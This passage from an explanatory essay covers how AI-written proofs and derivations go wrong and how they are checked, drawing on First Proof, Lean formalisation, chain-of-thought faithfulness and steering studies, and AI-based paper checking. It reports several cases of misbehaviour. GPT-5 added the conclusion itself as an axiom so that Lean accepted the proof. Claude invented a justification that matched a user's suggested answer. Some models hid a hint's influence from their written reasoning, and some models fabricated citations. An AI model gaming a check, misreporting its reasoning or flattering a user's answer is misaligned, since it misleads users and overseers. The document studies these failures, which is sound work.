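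For the surface, a model correctly showed how to smooth the area around each corner. It then chose non-overlapping regions for the corners and the edges. This is impossible because every edge ends at a corner, so a region containing the whole edge must overlap the region around that corner. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, judged the proof repairable, but only with a lot of extra calculation.

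These types describe the finished proof, not how the model came to write it. A reformulated problem could be a misreading or a way around a difficulty. Some reformulations are also disclosed. Some attempts at a question by Paul Nelson openly solved a weaker problem, which gives the reader a partial result instead of a misleading one.

The best answer to Joe Kileel's question was essentially correct, and Tammy Kolda considered the best answer to her question better than her own answer because it needed less computation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee therefore exaggerate when they describe the models as consistently wrong.

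### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight failed. A manual audit found at least one smuggled premise in every proof but confirmed no fabricated citations.

One of the three questions, by Martin Hairer, concerns a probability measure that describes an interacting quantum field in three dimensions. He asked whether adding a smooth function to the field gives an equivalent measure, meaning one under which the same events have probability zero. It does not. One Flash proof began with the claim that the interacting field's measure is equivalent to that of a field without interactions, with the justification that this is "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions. The rest of the proof follows correctly from this claim, so checking the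 later steps would not have revealed the error.

To find smuggled premises automatically, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then had another model judge whether each claim needed support. All five claims it flagged were real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, no such phrase marked the fault. One of these proofs applied a real theorem about an integral to a modified integral that the theorem does not cover, which violates a scope condition, as in the benchmark problems. Checking the citation would not catch this fault, because the theorem exists.

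The audit is too small to show which type of failure is most common. Even if the eight proofs were independent, a model that fabricated citations in 31 percent of its proofs would have about a one in 20 chance of producing eight with no fabricated citations. The proofs were not independent, because the model made two or three attempts at each question. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had also picked the questions as likely examples of the first two types, and one person judged all the proofs. The citation check was lenient, leaving 6 of 22 citations unresolved and accepting another partly because a paper on gravitational waves had an author with the same surname. The audit does show that a proof can cite only real papers and still fail because of an unsupported premise, so looking up the references is not enough to verify a proof.

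### Hard steps and missing arguments

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger set of proofs for *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems in late May and had about 30 experts referee the 39 solutions. The editors passed 17 of them, five as essentially flawless. The referees often complained that solutions explained the routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments".

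Unlike the Flash audit, this test produced clear cases of fabricated citations. On a problem by Larry Guth, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Guth that does not contain it. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the model's deduction, which took only a few lines, was valid but circular.

In a subtler case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to prove that a random process can have only one long-run distribution. Its argument needed a property to hold at every starting point, but the result it cited gives the property only "almost everywhere", so it may fail on a set of points with probability zero. The solution itself had identified the property at every point as the key to the problem, so the incorrect citation left the hard part unproved. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

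Even specialists and developers can accept a convincing proof too early. Sienicki and Sienicki mention that one of OpenAI's attempts at the first set of questions seemed likely to be correct until outside experts criticised it.

A model can also leave a gap visible. At least four of the 19 solutions that the editors rejected included a statement that they were incomplete, and readers could see where the argument stopped.

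The way a test is scored can encourage or discourage such candour. If a wrong proof and a blank page both score zero, submitting a proof can never lower the score. In its third test, in October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, the expected score from submitting an answer with probability p of being right would be 2p − 1, so submitting would beat leaving a blank only when p is above one half.

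*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of ten problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a system that repeatedly uses Astra and other models, solved nine. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so some of its correct proofs did not properly cite their sources.

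### Adding 36 and 59

A reader can find a gap in a proof without knowing anything about the model, but identifying an invented justification also requires knowing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's March 2025 research, which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, includes two good examples of invented justifications.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. One path estimates roughly how large the sum is, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it during training.

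In the second example, the problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down to a whole number. The user said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The attribution graph showed that Claude had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, using the fact that the next step would multiply by 5. The cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the product is about 3.78 and the right answer is 3.

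*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* summarises a case in which Claude was not given the suggested answer. Its chain of thought described using a calculator, but the attribution graph showed that it had guessed. On an easier problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation in the graph. The same model can therefore describe its working accurately in one case and invent it in another, and the two accounts look much alike. A handful of traces is too few to show how common each is, particularly because attribution graphs describe an imitation of the network rather than the network itself.

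### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested more systematically whether models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. The five models tested came from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families and had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. None was a reasoning model. Every question had two possible answers. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, or whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of three objects.

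For each model and task, the researchers recorded the network's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the chain of thought. They averaged the vectors for the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The resulting direction serves as a linear probe, which predicts "yes" if the vector for a new question points more in that direction.

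The probes are measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the probes' AUC with the accuracy of the largest model from each family, with and without a chain of thought.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Probe AUC, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
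| Anachronisms | 87.4%, then 87.8% | 75.2%, then 87.0% | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8%, then 88.6% | 87.0%, then 86.4% | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Sports | 77.8%, then 89.0% | 79.6%, then 87.0% | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4%, then 89.6% | 78.4%, then 88.6% | 0.688 to 0.878 |

On anachronisms and social acceptability, the probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the first word of reasoning. They were weakest on logical deduction, where the chain of thought generally helped most, as one would expect if the models worked out those answers while writing.

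The probe for the smallest Qwen model must have picked up what the model was going to answer, including its mistakes, and not just the correct answer. The models usually answered correctly, but this one got only 67.2 percent of the anachronism questions right with a chain of thought, and its probe still had an AUC of 0.988. A probe that could detect only the correct answer would have done much worse on a model that was wrong this often.

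Even when a model's answer is predictable before it reasons, the reasoning can still change it. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20 percent of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so they could often do without the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted a misleading chain of thought, the models changed between 52 and 78 percent of their answers about anachronisms.

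### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

To test whether the probe's direction affected the answer or was only correlated with it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of that direction to the model's internal vector at every token the model wrote, a technique called steering. Steering often reversed answers that had been correct. Adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction changed fewer answers, especially in the two largest models.

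The chains of thought changed along with the answers. In one example, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible wrote after steering that he is a basketball player, and from this false premise validly concluded that the sentence was plausible. In another, the steered model was told that limes were the cheapest of three fruits and asked whether "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. It correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible.

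A second model, GPT-5-mini, classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 steered wrong answers. It labeled 47 as having false premises but a valid inference, 40 as having true premises but an invalid inference, and 108 as having both faults. It labeled the remaining five as sound, which must be a mistake because their answers were wrong. These counts are approximate, since a second run gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time.

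The researchers caused these errors deliberately, so the proportions do not measure how often models make them on their own. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, it may have pushed the answer directly as well as through any earlier commitment. Still, in the Messi example, a push towards "yes" was enough to make the model produce a specific false fact that supported "yes".

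The results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its probe reached an AUC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on its answers on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine most of their answers during the chain of thought, which is what their training rewards. That would be encouraging, but they tested only one such model with one steering method.

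### Prior beliefs and one-sided reasoning

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a similar pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's prior belief by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers when it had to respond without reasoning. They counted the belief as strong if most of the probability went to one answer.

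One study looked most closely at Mistral-7B, using multiple-choice questions about common sense. When the model strongly favored one answer before reasoning, it tended to write shorter explanations, with more about that answer and less about why the others were wrong. It was also more likely to end with that answer, even when it was wrong. These are correlations, and some would appear without any bias, since an easy question needs little explanation. The cases in which the model started out confident in a wrong answer are better evidence of bias, because its reasoning usually did not correct the mistake.

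The effect seems weaker on problems with formal steps to follow. A chain of thought raised Mistral's accuracy on algebra word problems from 21.7 to 34.3 percent but lowered it on the common-sense questions from 71.1 to 69.0 percent. The contrast was less sharp in OLMo2-7B, which gained 28 percentage points on algebra and 14 on common sense.

Wan and colleagues also expected a chain of thought to help more when the prompt supplied the relevant facts, since the model would then depend less on its prior beliefs. On one set of questions, supplying the facts roughly doubled the gain for two models, from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3. For OLMo, the gain fell slightly.

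A suggested answer can have a similar influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models from several families multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a chain of thought that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes applied before the chain of thought began could predict this, even when it was hard to detect from the text. Someone checking a derivation therefore has good reason not to tell the model what answer they expect.

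### When the explanation is invented but the result is right

An explanation can misdescribe how a model reached a result without casting doubt on the result. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, and carrying the 1 is a valid way to show this even if Claude did not compute the sum that way. Similarly, mathematicians often guess a result before they find a proof, and this does not make the proof less valid. An explanation is called faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Whether or not it is faithful, it establishes the result only if its premises are true and its steps are valid.

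Unfaithful explanations may be a sign that a task is easy for a model. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, published by Anthropic in 2023, reports that models wrote less faithful reasoning on easier addition problems, and that smaller models were often more faithful than larger ones. A model that can find the answer in a single pass relies less on the steps it writes down.

This defence works for a reader who checks every step. Many readers instead treat a convincing derivation as a sign that the answer is probably right. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, so the odds in favour of its answer are 4 to 1. If it produces a convincing derivation for 95 percent of its right answers but only 19 percent of its wrong ones, seeing such a derivation raises the odds to 20 to 1. If it can write an equally convincing derivation for any answer, the odds stay at 4 to 1.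 Schwartz's draft was closer to the second case, since Claude produced verifications and smooth plots for wrong results.

A missing argument also matters when the conclusion may well be true. One problem in the second First Proof test was about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. ProofCouncil's solution left out the hardest part of the proof and relied instead on a supposed fact from the literature. One of its citations for this fact covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after a long search for a proof they had found only some ideas for one.

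Faithfulness matters most to someone who wants to predict how a model will do on the next problem. A person who adds by carrying can add numbers of any length the same way, but a network that combines a rough estimate with a remembered final digit may not be able to. A reader couldn't tell this from the network's description of carrying.

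## What can check a derivation, and what each check misses

A reader can test a derivation without looking inside the network that wrote it. Most of the methods are much older than language models. Each detects some kinds of error and misses others, so a derivation can pass several checks and still be wrong.

### Testing the answer to the gas problem

The helium in the insulated cylinder does 1,384 J of work, whereas the constant-temperature formula gives 1,729 J. Checking the units does not show which answer is right, because both formulas give joules. It would catch a missing temperature, but not 5/2 written in place of 3/2, because pure numbers have no units.

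An energy balance does distinguish them. No heat enters, so the work must equal the internal energy the gas loses. A gas that stayed at 300 K would lose none, so the work would have to be zero, not 1,729 J.

But the same energy balance also holds for an answer that is further from the truth. A solver who inverts the volume ratio gets a final temperature of 476 K and work of −2,198 J. A gas that warms to 476 K gains 2,198 J, so the energy balances. The sign of the work shows the mistake, because a gas that pushes a piston outwards does positive work.

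Another test is to try a limiting case, an extreme version of the problem with a known answer. If the gas expands by only 1 percent, its temperature hardly changes, so the correct formula gives 24.7 J and the constant-temperature formula gives 24.8 J. The difference is much clearer for a very large expansion. The correct result levels off at about 3,740 J, which is all the internal energy the gas had at the start. The constant-temperature result exceeds that once the volume has grown about four and a half times, and it continues to rise without limit.

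| Fault | Units | Energy balance | Expansion of 1% | Very large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-temperature formula | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Volume ratio upside down | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Helium treated as diatomic throughout | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The gas expanded, so it cooled to 189 K" | Pass | Pass | No formula to test | No formula to test |

The third row assumes that the checker, like the solver, treats helium as diatomic. The solver's results, 227 K and 1,510 J, are consistent with each other under the diatomic heat capacity. With the correct heat capacity, a gas that cools to 227 K loses only about 906 J, so the balance fails. The numbers in the last row are correct, so no test of them can find the fault.

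Numerical substitution, which means putting numbers into both sides of an equation, is good at finding slips in algebra. The quantity T × V^(2/3) should be the same before and after the expansion, and it is with 189 K but not with 476 K. Substitution would also have helped the benchmark graders that rejected correct answers written in another form. But convenient numbers can hide a mistake. For example, a volume ratio of 1 gives the same result even if the ratio is upside down.

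Substituting numbers into the constant-temperature formula only confirms that it gives 1,729 J. A better numerical test starts from the first law, splitting the doubling of the volume into ten equal steps and, after each one, subtracting the work from the internal energy and recalculating the temperature. This crude simulation ends at about 184 K, with 1,453 J of work. That is 5 percent above the correct 1,384 J, but accurate enough to rule out 1,729 J, and smaller steps reduce the error.

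Computer algebra programs manipulate symbols by exact rules, so they seldom make a mistake in an integral. But the user has to specify what the symbols mean. If the user declares T constant when the temperature of the gas changes, the program will integrate nRT/V and return nRT ln(V₂/V₁), which is correct only for a gas at constant temperature.

A user can also ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This removes slips that vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of a slip, the chance that at least two of three attempts contain a slip is only about 3 percent. But if the model chooses the wrong law in seven attempts out of ten, a majority of three is right only 22 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single attempt. GPT-5.6-Sol misapplied the same law in all four attempts at the exploding projectile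 problem, so voting could not have helped there.

### What Lean verifies

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step, instead of in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular such language among mathematicians. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because mathematicians rely on far more results than any one of them could check.

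Someone using Lean writes the definitions, then the statement of the theorem, then the proof. The proof can use anything in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows one of a fixed set of logical rules, which never lead from true statements to a false one. The writer can't justify a step with "by a standard result" and has to name a theorem that Lean already has or prove the result. A proof that the kernel accepts has no invalid step and no gap. Lean would reject the unsupported step to 189 K, which passed every test of the numbers.

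This guarantee depends on the kernel having no errors. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let someone prove a false statement, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Users can guard against such bugs by exporting a proof and checking it with a separate program, as Lean's creator points out (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). A false proof would then have to get past both programs.

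Few mathematicians formalised their own papers until recently, because it took so much work. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it, and explains how. Kevin Buzzard, who introduced the post, wrote that he would probably not have believed this in 2024.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as a properly written statement.

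People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally adds two contradictory conditions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no case meets both.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the one in the paper, but some statements depend on very long definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. It argues that the best evidence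 that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense if a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

Around 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October came with some Lean code, but the three it withdrew over a sign error had none. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary and so does not verify that proof. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result. Each of the ten results it announced in August came with a Lean proof (The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*).

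Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of code. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When a model writes its own axioms

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit the gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning. They gave 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The model had to translate the premises into axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and the conclusion into a theorem. It then had to prove the theorem, prove its negation or answer that the conclusion was uncertain.

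When a model did all this in a single pass and was free to choose its answer, its "true" and "false" answers were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. When the prompt gave it a wrong answer to prove, it usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two steps. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed further, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after an earlier attempt had failed. The design may have encouraged it, because the model could not go back and correct a poor translation.

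Comparing the code before and after exposes an added axiom. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added any, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, which this comparison cannot reveal. In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Nothing in the formal version connected Tokyo with those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It answered "true", which was the expected answer, so neither Lean nor the answer key revealed the mistake.

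Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. In ordinary mathematics, a theorem built on Mathlib normally needs only three standard axioms, so an added one is easy to notice. In these logic problems, every premise was an axiom, so an invented axiom looked much like the rest.

### Library theorems that do not exist

Lean does catch many other mistakes in formal proofs. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, the study of limits, continuity and infinite processes. Half came mainly from undergraduate textbooks and half from PhD qualifying exams.

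To avoid formal statements that didn't match the original problems, experts wrote them and three others translated each one back into ordinary mathematics. One exam problem is to prove that a certain kind of set contains a point nearest to any given point. This is false if the set is empty, so the formal version adds the condition that it isn't. Whoever wrote the exam presumably took that condition for granted.

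Pu and colleagues sorted the models' failures into four types.

| Error | Typical example |
|---|---|
| Mathlib hallucination | The model guesses a theorem name that fits the library's naming style but does not exist |
| Type error | The model uses an ordinary real number where Lean expects a quantity that may be infinite |
| Incomplete proof | The model writes "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof |
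| Syntax error | The model uses a reserved symbol in the wrong place |

Mathlib hallucinations and incomplete proofs were the most common in samples from three models. An invented theorem name is the formal equivalent of a fabricated citation. A referee may have to search the literature to discover that a cited lemma does not exist, but Lean reports an unknown name as soon as it reaches it. (Some of the names did exist, and the model had only failed to open the part of the library that contains them.)

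The best model, GPT-5.5, proved 16 percent of the undergraduate theorems and 5 percent of the PhD-level ones within eight attempts. A model can score low in Lean even when it knows the mathematics. The open Chinese model GLM-5.1 wrote ordinary-language proofs of 90 undergraduate and 75 PhD-level theorems that GPT-5.5 graded as correct. In Lean, with 32 attempts at each theorem, it proved one undergraduate theorem and no PhD-level ones.

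The test also limited each response to 32,000 tokens, far too few for projects on the scale of Anthropic's. By October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, described AI as remarkably good at both formal and informal proof. They worried that people might now formalise mathematics too quickly and do it badly.

### How far formal checking reaches into physics

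A formal derivation in physics has to assume physical laws, because mathematics alone can't prove them. *Lean4Physics* comes with a library that adds units to Lean, so that a length and a time have different types, and enters basic physical laws as definitions. Its 200 test problems list the relevant laws and conditions as hypotheses. In one problem, the hypotheses include the general formula for position under constant acceleration and a specific formula for position in metres, 3t² − 2t. The model has to prove that the acceleration is 6 metres per second squared and the starting velocity is −2 metres per second.

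Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 2025 models tested, found proofs for 40.5 percent of the 200 problems within 16 attempts when the prompt included the library. But the people who wrote the problems had already chosen which laws to apply, and many physics derivations go wrong by applying the wrong law.

If someone enters W = nRT ln(V₂/V₁) as a hypothesis about the insulated cylinder, Lean will accept a proof that the gas does 1,729 J of work, because that follows from the hypothesis. If a library instead states that the work is nRT ln(V₂/V₁) when the temperature stays constant, the solver has to prove that the temperature stays constant before using the formula, which is impossible from a correct description of the cylinder. Formal proof can therefore catch a violated scope condition, provided that the law includes the condition and the description of the cylinder is correct.

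The same limit applies to much harder results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equation, which describes a fluid pushed by an outside force, can become infinite after a finite time. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Headlines and inside stories* that some 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and that Lean verified the result. The theorem is about the equation, but an actual fluid consists of molecules, so the equation would stop describing it accurately before any speed became infinite.

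Much of theoretical physics has no formal library. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a formula that GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured and an internal model had proved. The formula gives a scattering amplitude, a number from which physicists calculate the probability that particles interact in a certain way. One participant in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026) suspected that proving the formula in Lean would need a good deal more than Mathlib contains.

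The physicists used older methods instead. They checked the solution by hand with a recursion that builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer. They also showed that the formula obeys several known identities and behaves correctly as one particle's energy approaches zero. According to their paper, none of these properties is evident from the formula. That makes these checks more convincing than the ones Claude wrote for Schwartz, which were bound to succeed.

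The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim suspects Lean is part of the reason mathematicians have led the way in using AI (*We are in the era of Science Slop*). Physicists still depend largely on expert readers, who can be wrong too. *Physics Letters B* published an article by Steve Hsu whose main idea came from GPT-5. Oppenheim later concluded it was nonsense, though it took him a while to see why (*Theoretical Physics Slop*).

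### Models as checkers

A language model can look for mistakes in an ordinary paper without a formal version of it. Precision and recall measure how well it does this. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the model reports.

In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1 percent and a precision of 6.1 percent. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again. Later that year, *To Err Is Human* described a checker built on GPT-5. Human experts examined 316 mistakes it reported in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2 percent. The two precision figures are not directly comparable because experts in the later test could confirm mistakes that nobody had noticed before.

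More recent models have done well at checking mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, and all of them were real mistakes. One of the five was his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a fault in the proof of a theorem in a section he had long doubted.

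Many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich. The post also reports a search for counterexamples to claims in preprints, in which about 6 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 had a central claim that needed reworking. Of 137 papers from August and September, two (1.5 percent) did. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36 to 61 percent.

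If authors' use of AI caused this improvement, the figures probably overstate it. Once an author has removed the errors that one model can find, a similar model will find fewer. Errors that such models tend to miss could be as common as before.

### The 872 errors in astrophysics

According to a widely shared post in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, starting with the 200 most cited. In its own description, the project was an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) found that most of them had received only a shallow screening for signs such as copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases. That screening turned up very little.

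Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the reported errors in papers he knew. The first concerned how the chemical make-up of galaxies varies with their mass. The paper reported that its simulations agreed with observations, and Claude objected that the agreement depended on mixing calibrations, the rules that convert measured light into chemical content.

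Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and so not an error. Claude's proposed correction relied on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone. Torrey also co-wrote a paper criticising the original claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it. Schwartz had similarly reported in Anthropic's *Vibe physics* that he needed expertise in the field to judge Claude's accuracy.

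Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the model's own mistakes. The few cases that one expert happened to know are not enough to establish what share are mistakes, and some of the others may well be real errors. But many false alarms would not be surprising in a search this large. If each of the 659 papers makes 50 claims that a model can examine, and the model wrongly objects to one sound claim in every hundred, it would report about 330 errors that do not exist. Castillo-Ramirez had only five reports and checked each one himself.

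The subject matter probably matters too. A counterexample proves that a theorem is false as stated, but whether a simulation "matches" observations depends on how close a match the field expects.

### Shared blind spots

Checking one model's work with a second model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose a solver gets 10 percent of derivations wrong and a checker misses a tenth of those errors. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, 1 percent of all derivations will contain an error the checker misses. But if half of the solver's errors come from a false belief that the checker shares, at least 5 percent will.

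Models from different developers can miss the same fault. Kim and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to judge whether the Lean translations were faithful, and it missed DeepSeek-R1's change to the Olympics premise. It also missed a change in another problem, where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, even though DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought mentioned this interpretation.

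OpenAI had one of its models exchange messages with ChatGPT to help verify its attempts at the first set of First Proof questions (OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*). OpenAI was still confident at first in the attempt that outside experts later criticised. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation, so it is weak evidence about how well such exchanges work.

A model can also catch the kinds of errors it makes itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs in a very simple logical notation, which a program then checked. Within a longer proof, the models often wrote an invalid step that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own.

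Checking each step separately would catch errors like these, but it can miss others. The line "W = nRT ln(V₂/V₁) = 1,729 J" uses a true law and correct arithmetic. A checker who sees only that line can't tell that the law doesn't apply here, because the word "insulated" is in the question.

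## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from faulty reasoning

A model can answer 227 K for the helium in the insulated cylinder because it used a wrong fact, because it applied a rule outside the conditions where it holds, or because it had learned helium's heat-capacity ratio but failed to retrieve it. Even a thousand such answers would not show which fault is most common.

Let k be the probability that a model produces the fact a question needs, and r the probability that it uses the fact correctly once it has it. If the model cannot succeed without the fact, its score is k × r. A score of 45 percent could come from k = 0.9 and r = 0.5, or from k = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Giving the model every fact it needs would raise the score to 50 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second.

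Researchers have tried several ways to tell missing knowledge from faulty reasoning. They can ask the model about the fact in a separate question, put the fact in the prompt, compare problems that need the same steps but different facts, or set problems in an invented world that the model has no facts to recall about.

### Asking about the fact separately

A paired question checks whether a model knows a fact it needs for another item. Measurements of the compositionality gap do this by asking about each hop separately. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) applied the idea to medicine in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They gave six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, short descriptions of patients or trial results, each with a statement. The models had to say whether the description entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral").

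One item describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 milligrams of the drug metformin twice a day. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The expected answer is "contradiction", because this dose is dangerous for someone whose kidneys work so poorly. One paired question is whether the dose is unsafe for her because it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. Another makes the opposite claim, which the model should reject.

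The table averages the published scores over the six models, with and without a chain of thought.

| Task | Reasoning items | Paired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether trial results show that a drug works | 46% | 93% |
| Combining drug, dose and patient | 5% | 96% |
| Weighing a doctor's diagnosis against the evidence | 24% | 93% |
| Judging risk | 9% | 86% |

The models answered 91.8 percent of the paired questions correctly. Their accuracy on the reasoning items was 25 percent according to the paper's abstract, though the scores in its tables average 21 percent. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to use it.

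Errors on the paired questions cannot account for a gap this wide. Each item had two paired questions, so even if every wrong answer concerned a different item, only about 16 percent of the items would be affected, whereas the models failed 79 percent. But faulty reasoning is only one of the remaining explanations.

Random guessing among three labels scores 33 percent, so 21 percent is worse than chance. A model that knew the facts and reasoned badly in no particular direction would do better. To stay below chance, a model has to keep choosing a label that the answer key seldom uses. The models did answer consistently, with 87 percent of the responses to an average item agreeing. On the drug-and-dose items, o3 gave the expected label in none of its 200 responses. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model and the worst at the paired questions, had the best score on risk, at about 26 percent. The low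 scores seem to reflect, at least partly, a disagreement about what the labels mean.

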